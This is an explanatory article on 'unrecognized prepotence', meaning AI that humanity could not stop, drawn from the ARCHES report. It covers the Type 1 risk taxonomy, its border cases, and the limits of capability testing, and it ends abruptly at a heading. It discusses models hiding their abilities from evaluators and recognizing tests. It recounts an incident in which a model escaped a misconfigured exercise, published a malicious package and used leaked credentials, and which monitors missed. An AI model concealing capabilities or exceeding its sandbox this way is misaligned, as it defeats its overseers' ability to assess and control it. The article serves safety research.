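# Unrecognized prepotence: deploying AI without realizing that humanity could not stop it

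## What prepotence means in the ARCHES report

Unrecognized prepotence is a category of risk in which developers deploy an AI technology without realizing that humanity could not stop its effects, and those effects make human survival impossible. Critch and Krueger (2020) introduced the category, and this sense of the word "prepotence", in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Andrew Critch was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, and David Krueger was at Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal. They wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction, and wanted to start thinking about its technical problems. Most of the report considers how each of twenty-nine research directions might help or do harm.

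Critch and Krueger use the concept of prepotence to identify dangerous technologies in a way that would still work if AI developed along lines nobody expected. They say outright that they are not trying to show that AI is likely to cause extinction, and they thought the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to cause it. They chose extinction over catastrophe in general because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad.

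### The definition

The ARCHES report calls an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat (for now, the Earth) in a way that is both "at least as impactful as humanity" and "unstoppable to humanity". The first condition means that the change is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The second means that no collective of humans existing at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if every one of them suddenly agreed that they should. A technology is still prepotent if people could redirect the transformation but not halt it.

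The assumption of unanimity makes this a demanding standard. Many things are hard to stop only because people disagree about stopping them, or because each country waits for the others. If everyone on Earth were determined to end carbon emissions, for example, emissions would fall very fast, though with terrible consequences. A prepotent technology would continue even if everyone agreed to stop it. On the web page for the report, Critch describes prepotent AI more loosely, as "impossible or very difficult to 'turn off'". The words "very difficult" cover many cases that the formal definition excludes.

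The definition also concerns what deployment *would* do, so a program can be prepotent before anyone deploys it. The definition doesn't refer to intelligence, goals or agency. By an "AI system" Critch and Krueger mean any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or were built by the same people. So a whole economy could qualify. They imagine autonomous corporations that displace human ones in finance and manufacturing, then in mining and forestry, until the machines can sustain and expand an economy with no humans in it. Humanity would have lost its trade leverage. The machine economy could then be prepotent as a whole, even if people could have shut down any one of the corporations on its own.

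### Three capabilities that might be enough

Critch and Krueger think such a technology is probably possible. They see no reason why humans, a product of evolution, could never be surpassed at controlling the physical environment. They then describe three kinds of capability that might allow a technology to surpass humans.

The ARCHES report calls an AI system technologically autonomous if it can outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research and engineering. Such a system might build other prepotent systems, or become prepotent itself by expanding its activities in the physical world in a way that humans cannot contend with, much as other animals cannot contend with human industry.

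Prepotence through replication speed requires far less capability. The system copies itself and consumes the Earth's resources too quickly for civilization to intervene. ARCHES compares this to a virus killing a large animal. The virus takes cells apart to get material for more viruses, and the animal dies as a side effect. The virus only has to be good at one narrow task, getting past the host's immune system, and doesn't need to be more intelligent than the host.

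The last capability is social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as an example, attributing it in large part to the "highly influential natural language outputs" of one man during a time of political unrest.

These examples, especially the virus, show that a system could be dangerous without being good at everything. They are weaker evidence that any system would be unstoppable. The Nazi case shows how much harm persuasion can do, but other countries ended that harm by defeating Germany. Replication speed is the only one of the three that Critch and Krueger say would by itself constitute prepotence, and that is almost true by definition, because their description includes "too quickly for human civilization to intervene." They say only that the other two might or could lead to prepotence.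 The list can help a developer see where to look for prepotence, but it gives no thresholds for how fast a system must replicate, or how persuasive it must be, to qualify.

The worry about speed is older than the report. Critch and Krueger quote Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is over. Alan Turing went further in 1951, saying that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

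### Transformative AI and superintelligence

Prepotent AI is related to an older concept, "transformative AI", which the funder Open Philanthropy used for AI with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Critch and Krueger say this roughly matches the first condition of their own definition, which makes prepotent AI the part of transformative AI that humans cannot stop. If anything, their first condition is stricter, since it covers all of humanity's impact to date and not a single revolution. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also notes that AI progress which disempowered all humans would count as transformative in Open Philanthropy's sense. But plenty of transformative AI would not be prepotent, because a technology could remake the world economy and still leave people able to shut it down.

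Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid the better-known concept of superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. They argue that an AI technology does not need all of those competencies to threaten human survival, so anyone who waits for superintelligence before worrying may wait too long. Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable also seem to them to assume that it would be something like a rational agent with goals, and they prefer not to rely on that assumption. They instead look for "minimum viable existential risks", the smallest sets of capabilities that would be enough to threaten human survival.

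This is why CHAI's announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), describes prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to come before it. Critch adds that it is also weaker than human-level AI. "Weaker" must mean that prepotence may require fewer abilities, not that any human-level AI would be prepotent. A single machine with the abilities of an ordinary person would be human-level AI, but its owner could unplug it.

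Whether superintelligence implies prepotence is less clear. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a commentary on the report, raises the question of whether a superintelligence that is *not* prepotent is even a meaningful idea. It seems to be, at least in theory. A superintelligent system that shuts down whenever its operators ask is not prepotent, although they can stop it only as long as it cooperates. A system could also be both prepotent and kind. In a podcast interview that the commentary quotes, Critch describes a powerful system "looking after you, but not letting you control it".

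### Unsurvivable AI and the order of events

Prepotence is about control, so Critch and Krueger use a further term for the cases that end in extinction. They call a prepotent AI *misaligned* if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. They abbreviate misaligned prepotent AI to MPAI and also call it unsurvivable AI. This is much narrower than the usual meaning of "misaligned", which is failing to act in accordance with somebody's values. Humanity has no single set of values to compare a system with, but nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. Under this definition, a prepotent system that kept humanity alive in permanent misery would not be misaligned, and *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a reader's digest of the report, notes that the definition leaves out some very bad outcomes.

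In a narrow set of cases, AI could also be unsurvivable without being prepotent, because humanity might go extinct even though it could have saved itself at every step. Critch and Krueger set this case aside, partly because they suspect that prepotent AI would be unsurvivable by default. They also leave open what it means to "bring about" unsurvivable conditions. If one system builds a second, and the second makes the Earth uninhabitable, it is not obvious whether the first brought that about.

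Technologies change after release, so the report also needs a way to date these things. A *prepotent AI deployment event* happens when someone deploys a prepotent technology, or when a technology already in use becomes prepotent. Critch and Krueger count both because humanity loses control in much the same way in each. They define transformative and MPAI deployment events on the same pattern. Each event leaves people with less room than the one before:

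- After a transformative event, a huge change is coming, but humans might still stop or reverse it.
- After a prepotent event they cannot stop it, though they might still channel it.
- After an MPAI event they can no longer prevent their own extinction.

All unsurvivable AI is prepotent and all prepotent AI is transformative, so the events can only occur in one order. If T is the time of each event, then

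T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(MPAI).

The three events may happen at the same time, as they would if someone released an unsurvivable system into a world with no transformative AI. They may also happen years apart, or the later ones may never happen. The last event marks the point of no return, but nobody has to die at that moment, and extinction could follow much later.

### Hard cases

Suppose an AI system schedules most of the world's food deliveries, and its effects are large enough to meet the first condition. People no longer have the staff or records to do the job by hand. The system doesn't resist shutdown, and engineers could cut its power in an afternoon, but millions of people would then starve. Is the system prepotent?

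Critch and Krueger discuss a similar case. They warn that "just turn it off" is no longer a workable strategy when a system, such as one that distributes food, is too deeply embedded in society for shutdown to be "politically viable". But their definition of prepotence sets political viability aside. If every human agreed to accept the famine, politics would not prevent the shutdown. Read literally, the definition implies that humans can stop this system, so it is not prepotent. Critch's looser phrase, "very difficult", suggests that it is.

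The literal reading seems too quick. Humans must be able to stop the system's impact, and stopping the machine may not achieve that. If the shutdown kills a large part of humanity, it replaces one enormous transformation with another, and merely altering the impact doesn't count as stopping it. In their discussion of shutdown methods, Critch and Krueger also write that people generally want a shutdown to hand control safely to humans or to other AI systems, which a blackout followed by a famine would not do. But the definition sets no deadline, so a unanimous humanity could spend five years training dispatchers and then switch the system off. It is probably sensible to conclude that a passive food system is not prepotent as long as people have time to replace it. This amends the definition more than it applies it, though, because Critch and Krueger never say how much harm or effort stopping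 a system can involve before humans no longer count as able to stop it.

Assuming that everyone agrees to stop the system also complicates the idea that social acumen could make it prepotent. A manipulative system gets its way by shaping what people want or by keeping them divided. If everyone suddenly agreed to stop it, it would lose that power and keep only what it had already acquired, such as factories or weapons. So persuasion produces prepotence only after it has given the system control over things that people cannot win back by agreement alone. A system that could keep humans divided forever might be unstoppable in practice and still fall outside the definition, which is a real gap because humans rarely all agree.

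People always act with tools, so the definition has to allow for some, but the phrase "collective of humans" leaves unclear whether those tools include other AI systems. If any AI may help, very little is prepotent so long as some equally powerful system is on humanity's side. If none may, the definition ignores defenses that people might really have. A reasonable compromise is to count only the AI systems that humans can themselves stop. With a helper they could not stop, humans would face the same problem again, and since an "AI system" can be any collection of decision-making units, the helper and its opponent might together make up a prepotent one. On this reading, whether a technology is prepotent could depend on how good the world's defenses are.

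Critch and Krueger's definition already includes that dependence on the surrounding world, because it makes prepotence "relative to humanity". They also consider applying the idea between human groups, with a treaty to prevent AI technologies that would make one population "relatively prepotent" over another. Because prepotence is relative, it can change when either the system or humanity changes. In one of their scenarios, a deployed system stays the same while humanity gets weaker, say because a war destroys resources or the capacity to coordinate. Humanity's new vulnerability makes the system unsurvivable, and therefore prepotent if it was not already, and its developers could not detect the change by inspecting its code.

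## What counts as unrecognized prepotence

Critch and Krueger sort the possible routes to an unsurvivable deployment into five types, 1a to 1e. Because they were writing for AI developers, they based the types on what the developers knew and wanted. Unrecognized prepotence is Type 1b. A system that becomes unstoppable because a war has weakened humanity therefore counts only if its developers did not foresee the change.

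### The decision tree

The types come from a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions. A reader answers the questions about a case in order and stops at the first type that fits.

| Type | Name | A case belongs here if |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Uncoordinated MPAI development | no single team was primarily responsible for developing the technology |
| 1b | Unrecognized prepotence | one team was responsible, but it did not recognize that the technology was or would become prepotent |
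| 1c | Unrecognized misalignment | the team recognized the prepotence, but not that the technology was or would become unsurvivable |
| 1d | Involuntary MPAI deployment | the team recognized both, and the deployment event happened without its permission |
| 1e | Voluntary MPAI deployment | the team recognized both and permitted the deployment event anyway |

A machine economy that no longer needs humans is a Type 1a case, since no single company or government builds it. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that interviewed Critch about the report, Critch thinks existential risk is most likely to come from the side effects of many AI systems and their owners competing with each other. That is closer to Type 1a than to Type 1b.

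Type 1c covers developers who know or suspect that they have built something unstoppable and want to use it to improve the world permanently, but overestimate how well they have aligned it. Type 1d covers developers who know about the danger and try not to release the technology. They might release it by accident, hackers or soldiers might take it from them, or a running copy might acquire the goal of being deployed and escape. Type 1e covers developers who know about the danger and deploy the technology anyway. They may not care about human survival, they may hope to threaten an enemy with a technology they wrongly think they can control, or someone, perhaps an AI system, may have persuaded them with confusing moral arguments.

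The question about prepotence comes before the question about misalignment, so a team that is wrong about both falls under Type 1b. Suppose developers release what they think is a harmless scheduling tool, but it is in fact unstoppable and lethal. This case is Type 1b whatever they believed about the tool's alignment. If Critch and Krueger had put the questions in the opposite order, the same disaster would count as unrecognized misalignment. The label therefore doesn't identify the more important mistake, and a long list of Type 1b scenarios would not be evidence that developers rarely misjudge alignment.

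The tree covers only MPAI deployment events, which are fatal by definition. If a team unknowingly releases an unstoppable system and humanity survives, the team has failed to recognize prepotence, but the release is not a Type 1b event or any other type in the tree. The tree also excludes a system that comes close to being unstoppable before its developers notice and withdraw it. A record of near misses would therefore need a wider category. Critch and Krueger use the phrase "unrecognized prepotence" more widely when they argue that a technology with this property is "relatively likely" to be unsurvivable, since that claim would be trivial if the phrase covered only fatal cases.

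Developers have until the technology is both deployed and prepotent to recognize the danger. If they release a system that people can still stop, and notice six months later that it will soon be unstoppable, this is not a case of unrecognized prepotence. If they then fail to withdraw it, the case belongs to one of the later types.

### Before and after release

Critch and Krueger divide Type 1b according to which comes first, deployment or prepotence.

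In "deployment, then prepotence", developers release a technology that people could stop, and it later becomes unstoppable, to the developers' surprise. They might get too little information about how the system relates to the world after its release, pay too little attention to the information they get, or study it carefully and still be unable to work out what it implies. Better monitoring would help with the first problem, and a company could address the second by making somebody responsible for reading the reports. Neither measure would help developers who have all the information but don't know what an approaching loss of control looks like.

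In "prepotence, then deployment", the technology is already prepotent when the developers release it. Either they never tried to assess whether it was, or they tried and failed to do so accurately. An assessment might fail, for example, because the system behaves in ways that hide what it can do.

The two sub-cases call for different precautions. A perfect test of a system's current abilities would rule out "prepotence, then deployment". It would do much less to prevent "deployment, then prepotence", because people could still stop the system when it was tested, so it would correctly pass. For that case, the developers would also need to forecast what the system will learn, what other people will connect it to and how strong humanity will be.

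AI systems that build other AI systems can lead to either sub-case. Critch and Krueger write that a system with the potential to create prepotent "descendants", deliberately or by accident, presents a Type 1b risk. Their example, which they call unlikely but theoretically enlightening, is a system that searches the space of computer programs without constraint and might write one that is or becomes prepotent. The search system itself doesn't have to be powerful. If a team runs the search in a laboratory and releases the result without understanding it, prepotence comes before deployment. If the team has already released the search system, deployment comes first, at least if the system and its descendants count as one technology. Critch and Krueger add that it may be hard to predict which systems will create descendants, or even to detect that one has.

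### Social conditions that feed Type 1b

Critch and Krueger call Types 1a to 1e "Tier 1" risks because each leads directly to an unsurvivable deployment. Tier 2 risks are social conditions that make Tier 1 events more likely. The four that Critch and Krueger describe are unsafe development races, economic displacement of humans, human enfeeblement, and impaired discussion of existential safety, though they don't claim that the list is complete.

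In a development race, two teams compete for the wealth or power they expect the better system to bring, and each takes risks that society would consider irresponsible. Both may understand the dangers and still move resources from safety to capabilities. This affects Type 1b fairly directly, because checking whether a system is prepotent takes time and doesn't improve the system. A team in a hurry can skip the check or stop before it is accurate, and Critch and Krueger give these as the two causes of "prepotence, then deployment". Critch and Krueger agree with earlier arguments by Nick Bostrom and others that races make such disasters more likely, but they don't estimate by how much.

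Human enfeeblement means that people become physically or mentally weaker because AI systems assist them or interfere with them. Critch and Krueger worry that people and institutions with poorer judgment will mismanage the dangerous technologies they inherit. They think this might raise the chance of every Tier 1 type except voluntary deployment. Though they don't spell this out, enfeeblement could also contribute to Type 1b in particular, because prepotence is relative to humanity. Weaker humans could make it easier for an AI system to become prepotent and harder for people to notice. Critch and Krueger suggest tracking attention span, literacy, numeracy and working memory, among other things, to detect a widespread decline.

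The other two conditions are less closely connected to Type 1b. Economic displacement leads mainly to Type 1a, through the machine economy. Impaired discussion could contribute to Type 1b if engineers who suspect that a system is too powerful keep quiet to avoid sounding alarmist or reminding their colleagues of science fiction.

### Border cases

Suppose Group A deploys an AI system to manage an online service for developing machine learning models. The system is not prepotent, because it lacks a key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm, and Group A's system learns about it, uses it to acquire the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Critch and Krueger use this example to illustrate Type 1a, even though it resembles "deployment, then prepotence" and Group A may be astonished. They reason that neither group was solely responsible for the result,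 so the first question settles the classification. The case could still be Type 1a if some members of each group had seen the danger and continued because doing so benefited their own group.

The wording here ("one could argue") is rightly cautious, because almost all software uses other people's published work. If Group B had released its algorithm ten years earlier, and Group A had forgotten that its system could read the algorithm, it would be more natural to hold Group A primarily responsible and call the case Type 1b.

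Suppose that a single team thinks there is a 20% chance that its system is prepotent, and deploys it anyway. The tree allows only a yes or no answer to whether the team recognized the prepotence. Yes seems the better answer, because Critch and Krueger's account of Type 1c describes developers who "realize or suspect" that their system is prepotent, which implies that a serious suspicion counts as recognition. One could argue for no, since the team thought that people could probably stop the system, but the team knew about the danger and its mistake was to deploy the system anyway. The case then falls under Type 1c or, if the team also suspected that the system would be lethal, Type 1e.

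This reading needs a threshold, though, and Critch and Krueger don't supply one. A careful team would give almost any powerful system some small chance of being prepotent. If the smallest suspicion counted as recognition, careful teams could never cause a Type 1b event. The 20% could also be an average, with some developers convinced of the danger and others dismissing it. Critch and Krueger suggest that Type 1a may be a better description when developers are too poorly coordinated to have a clear consensus.

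Thieves might deploy a stolen system without realizing that it is prepotent. Whether this counts as unrecognized prepotence depends only on what the developers knew. If the developers knew that the system was both prepotent and unsurvivable, the event is Type 1d, a category in which Critch and Krueger include hackers and armed groups who act "perhaps without knowledge of its misalignment or prepotence". If the developers didn't realize that it was prepotent either, the event is Type 1b. Thieves who make large changes to the system are harder to classify, since they arguably become developers themselves. Critch and Krueger warn that careless developers who reimplement a powerful system could cause Type 1b events, among others.

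The case of the war appears under Type 1d, as a "conversion by external failures". But Critch and Krueger limit their Type 1d examples to events that the developers see coming, because Types 1b and 1c already cover the others. If nobody foresaw that the war would leave humanity unable to stop the system, the case is Type 1b. Developers don't usually forecast wars, so most such cases would probably be Type 1b. That classification implies only that the developers didn't know, and leaves open whether they should have known.

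Critch and Krueger don't say whether using a system only inside the laboratory counts as deploying it. They evidently don't count merely running it as deployment, because they describe developers who experiment on a dangerous technology while trying to prevent its deployment. But if a laboratory lets a system write its software or direct its research, it is less clear whether that counts.

Whether internal use counts as deployment can change a case's type. Suppose a team starts using a prepotent system internally in January, recognizes its prepotence in February and releases it in March, wrongly believing that it is aligned. If internal use is deployment, the team recognized the prepotence a month too late, and the case is Type 1b. If the system was only deployed in March, the team recognized the prepotence in time, and the case is Type 1c. Critch and Krueger suggest elsewhere that shutting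 a system down might mean that it is "no longer exerting control over the environment". By analogy, a system could count as deployed once it starts to exert such control, wherever the computer is. A model that only answers test questions would then not be deployed, while one that manages the laboratory's network probably would be.

### The 2023 taxonomy

Critch returned to the subject three years later with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) presents another decision tree, this time for large-scale harm to society from AI. In a forum post with the same title, Critch (2023) described the paper as partly a response to calls for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong. The method resembles fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an outcome they want to avoid and branch on conditions until they have covered every way of reaching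 it. Critch and Russell acknowledge that covering everything guarantees very little, since classifying harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive but useless.

They first ask whether a unified group was primarily accountable for creating the technology, much as in the 2020 tree. If so, they ask whether the creators expected it to have a major impact on society. If the creators did not, the case is Type 2, "Bigger than expected", the type closest to unrecognized prepotence. Type 3, "Worse than expected", covers creators who wanted a large impact but did not anticipate the harm. The remaining types cover creators who knowingly tolerate harm, and criminals or states that intend it.

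Critch and Russell illustrate Type 2 with two fictional stories. In one, a social media company generates a large body of artificial hate speech to train its filters, the text leaks, and people who want to incite hatred start using it. In the other, a chatbot helps people talk about stress. Users in a six-month trial report large benefits and almost never regret using it, so the developers put a free version online that works without an internet connection. Eventually more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. The bot often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress. Whole groups of friends now receive the same advice, and they take it much more seriously than isolated users did. The trial never tested this situation. Many leave their jobs or colleges together, unemployment rises and public education suffers. The trial results were accurate for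 the people in it, and the harm can occur without any change to the program.

To prevent such outcomes, Critch and Russell call for professional standards that encourage developers to predict them, and for AI systems that limit their own impact. A system might predict the size of an action's effects with an internal model of the world, or a trusted outside source could give it an impact score to control. They also want systems to account for how many copies are running, because advice to spend a lunch break in Central Park gives one person a pleasant walk but would create a terrible crowd if a million copies of a bot gave it. They acknowledged in 2023 that the methods for controlling impact were preliminary and that researchers had not applied them to natural language systems.

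These remedies are better suited to the chatbot than to an unrecognized prepotent system. Counting copies doesn't help much if a single copy is powerful enough, and developers who misjudge what a system can do may also misjudge whether its limits will hold.

Critch and Russell's Type 2 requires societal-scale harm instead of extinction, so it includes disasters that people survive and can learn from. It also doesn't require the AI to be prepotent. The chatbot's developers can't recall the copies that people have downloaded, but it isn't prepotent, because everyone could agree to stop taking its advice. Creators in a Type 2 case misjudge the size of the impact instead of whether humans could stop it, which is the mistake in Type 1b. A team might correctly expect its system to transform world trade but wrongly assume that people could always switch it off. If the system made human survival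 impossible, Critch and Krueger would call this Type 1b. Critch and Russell would call it Type 3, because the creators expected the impact but not the harm.

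## Why developers might miss it, and what tests can show

There is no standard test for prepotence, so a team that wrongly believes it could always switch its system off probably hasn't ignored one. In 2020 Critch and Krueger wrote that avoiding Type 1b events calls for a rigorous scientific theory of when an AI system might be or become prepotent. Developers still lack such a theory, and they have not agreed on what to measure or what value should cause concern.

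Experience with ordinary AI systems gives some reason to distrust an educated guess. Critch and Krueger describe an image classifier that labeled small pictures with 86% accuracy. Researchers could make it mislabel about 68% of the pictures by changing one pixel in each. People don't make mistakes like this, so they didn't expect a machine to make them. Because this was a hidden weakness and prepotence would be a hidden strength, the example supports only the general point that people predict AI systems badly when they reason by analogy with themselves.

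### Intuition in place of theory

In a 2018 draft of the ARCHES report, Critch argued that developers without a theory would fall back on their intuitions about experimental results, and that well-known biases would distort those intuitions. The published report doesn't contain this passage because a prospective coauthor, who later decided not to be an author, feared that academic AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science and asked Critch to remove it. Critch later published the passage as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, and wrote that he probably should have put it back into the report.

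One of the biases is the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's chance of personal success. Critch considered this "extremely pertinent" because prepotence is by definition a loss of human control. Many experiments on cognitive biases had failed to replicate by then, so he picked effects that had held up well. For the illusion of control, he cited a 1996 meta-analysis by Presson and Benassi that covered 53 experiments from 29 articles.

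The large number of experiments doesn't show how strong the effect would be among AI developers. Psychologists have often studied the illusion with games of chance, in which players have no control, whereas developers do control their systems for most of the development process. They might therefore overestimate their control of a new system without any special bias, simply by generalizing from earlier systems that they could always stop. Critch does cite research on software teams, but for a different bias, the tendency to keep investing in a failing approach, which he discusses under unrecognized misalignment.

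The other bias Critch cites for Type 1b is scope insensitivity. People's intuitive judgments often change very little when the thing they are judging becomes ten or a hundred times larger. Someone with this bias might react in much the same way to a system that could disrupt one industry and a system that could disrupt all of them. But Critch acknowledges that scope insensitivity can also produce overestimates, so it is a reason to expect inaccurate judgments about prepotence, but only a weak reason to expect that developers will miss it.

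Companies still rely partly on their staff's judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report that used an employee survey to help assess the danger from automated AI research. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged in its original review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The survey had problems with its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and METR's earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

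### Systems that hide what they can do

Even a careful assessment could fail if the system behaves in ways that conceal its abilities, which Critch and Krueger call capability obfuscation. This can happen even if no person or AI system intends it. Suppose a company trains many versions of a model and discards every version that displays a dangerous skill in testing. The remaining versions include some that lack the skill and some that have it but happen not to display it under test conditions. The more often the company repeats this, the more strongly it selects for models that look harmless in its tests, whether or not they are.

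Planning could have the same effect. A system that can reason about people might learn that developers withhold systems that seem too powerful, and work around that obstacle to pursue its objective. Critch's 2018 draft adds that the system would need a model of its own development process and some social acumen. Critch and Krueger say that one could call this "intentional deception", but they don't think the argument depends on attributing intentions to the system.

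A company can weaken the selection effect by never using the results of some tests to choose or train models. This would help much less against a system that can recognize tests. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which gives testers less reason to assume that the models would behave the same way elsewhere, though it doesn't show that they are hiding anything.

### What Critch and Krueger propose

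Deploying an AI system would directly test whether humanity could stop it, but nobody should run that test. Critch and Krueger write that "will this system overthrow human society after it is deployed?" is not an experiment anyone would like to carry out. Engineers have a similar problem with bridges and rockets, so they test the parts and use physics to work out what the results imply for the whole. Several research directions in the ARCHES report are meant to make something like this possible for AI.

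Direction 1, transparency and explainability, covers tools for inspecting a system's inner workings and finding out what its decisions depend on. These tools could reveal an ability that isn't apparent from the system's behavior. But Critch and Krueger discuss a technique whose ordinary-language explanations did not always match how the system had made its decision. Training a system to give explanations that people find convincing in effect trains it to deceive them whenever it has made a mistake. Critch and Krueger also worry that engineers might use transparency tools to build more complicated systems, and then discover that the tools no longer work on systems close to prepotence.

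Direction 2 is calibrated confidence reports. If a well-calibrated system assigns a 90% probability to each of many statements, about 90% of them turn out to be true. Developers could ask such a system how likely it is that a new AI technology is prepotent. But it is hard to see how anyone would establish that the answer was calibrated, since there is no collection of known prepotent systems to check it against. Critch and Krueger give the example of an investment adviser who promises a 99% chance of success but has no track record and has done almost no research. A sensible client would not believe the adviser, and a confidence report on prepotence would begin in a similar position. Developers could test the method on easier questions, such as which skills a model will acquire next, but they would then have to assume that its accuracy carried over to questions about prepotence.

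Direction 4, AI-assisted deliberation, would use AI to help people find and weigh arguments too complex for them to handle alone. Overseers with this help might notice signs of prepotence they would otherwise miss. They might also accept the assistant's mistakes, so they would need good reasons to trust it before relying on its assessment of another system.

Direction 5 seeks theories that predict what a decision-maker can and cannot do with a given amount of computation. It seems the most promising direction in principle, because it could work even if a system hides its abilities. With reliable upper bounds on ability, developers could show that a system has too little computation to be prepotent, however it behaves in tests. The bounds would also support Direction 26, on criteria for overseeing dangerous capacity, and give developers a clearer standard for when to worry about Type 1b.

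Nobody had such bounds in 2020. Critch and Krueger say the field had no satisfactory theory of rational thinking under computational limits. They describe some progress in a 2016 model, the logical inductor, which learns over time to make well-calibrated predictions, but the theory provides no upper limit on what a reasoner can do. Even a limit on thinking might not be enough, because fast replication may take little intelligence, and a system that spreads to other computers is no longer limited to the computing power its developers gave it.

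### What recent evidence measures

The most detailed recent evidence is about automated AI research, which is one part of technological autonomy. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, by Lorica (2026), summarizes METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

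The figure of two is uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Even a confirmed doubling would be far from technological autonomy, which means outperforming the world's best scientists and engineers combined.

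Anthropic's August risk report illustrates how hard it can be to tell when an AI system has crossed a line. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

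Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said it had met this threshold in an amended filing for its stock market listing in November 2026. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, had already written that Anthropic seemed to be past the threshold.

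A rule that takes expectations into account is a sensible precaution against "deployment, then prepotence", where waiting for an observation could take too long. But these people disagreed about a rate of progress they had some idea how to measure. For prepotence, they would not have even a number like two to argue about. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

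Evaluators can test parts of the other two enabling capabilities in a similar way. To study replication, they can check whether a model can rent computers, copy itself onto them and keep the copies running. To study persuasion, they can compare people's opinions before and after a conversation with a model. High scores would be a reason for concern, but these tests measure only capabilities that contribute to prepotence. Whether a system is unstoppable also depends on how humanity responds, which is much harder to measure in a laboratory than what the model can do. A model that can copy itself is prepotent only if people can't find and delete the copies fast enough, and a model that changes individual opinions may still be unable to make a government hand over its resources.

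### When testers misunderstand the test

Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of the test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

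Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026, which the company identified only in August. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. When Anthropic later tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

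These incidents show, on a small scale, that competent testers can fail to realize that a system is able to affect the real world. They are not evidence of prepotence, because each involved a single copy of a model working on its assigned exercise.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of the systems a company might release are prepotent, and that a test wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 10,000 systems, 100 are prepotent and 9,900 are not. The table shows how much the test helps when it catches 70% of the prepotent systems, and how much it helps after obfuscation has cut that rate to 10%.

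| | Test catches 70% | Test catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Prepotent systems that pass | 30 | 90 |
| Other systems that pass | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Chance that a system which passes is prepotent | 0.32% | 0.95% |
| Chance that a system which fails is prepotent | 12.4% | 2.0% |

The first test is worth having because a pass lowers the chance of prepotence from 1% to about 0.32%. With obfuscation, a pass lowers it only to about 0.95%, so the company learns almost nothing. If the company still believes that the test catches 70% of prepotent systems, it will underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about three.

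Failed tests cause trouble too, because even with the better test, about seven out of eight alarms are false, and a team in a hurry will find it easy to explain away a true one. A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. But a system that hides an ability in one test may well hide it in another, and then passing the second test adds very little evidence that the system lacks the ability.

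These estimates depend on numbers that no real company has. If the initial chance of prepotence were 20%, a pass on the better test would leave a chance of about 7%, and a pass on the worse one about 19%. Testers also can't measure how often a test catches prepotent systems, because they have none to try the test on. They can train models to hide some lesser skill and see whether the test finds it. This is useful, but it doesn't show how well a much more capable system would hide its abilities.

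### Would gradual progress give warning?

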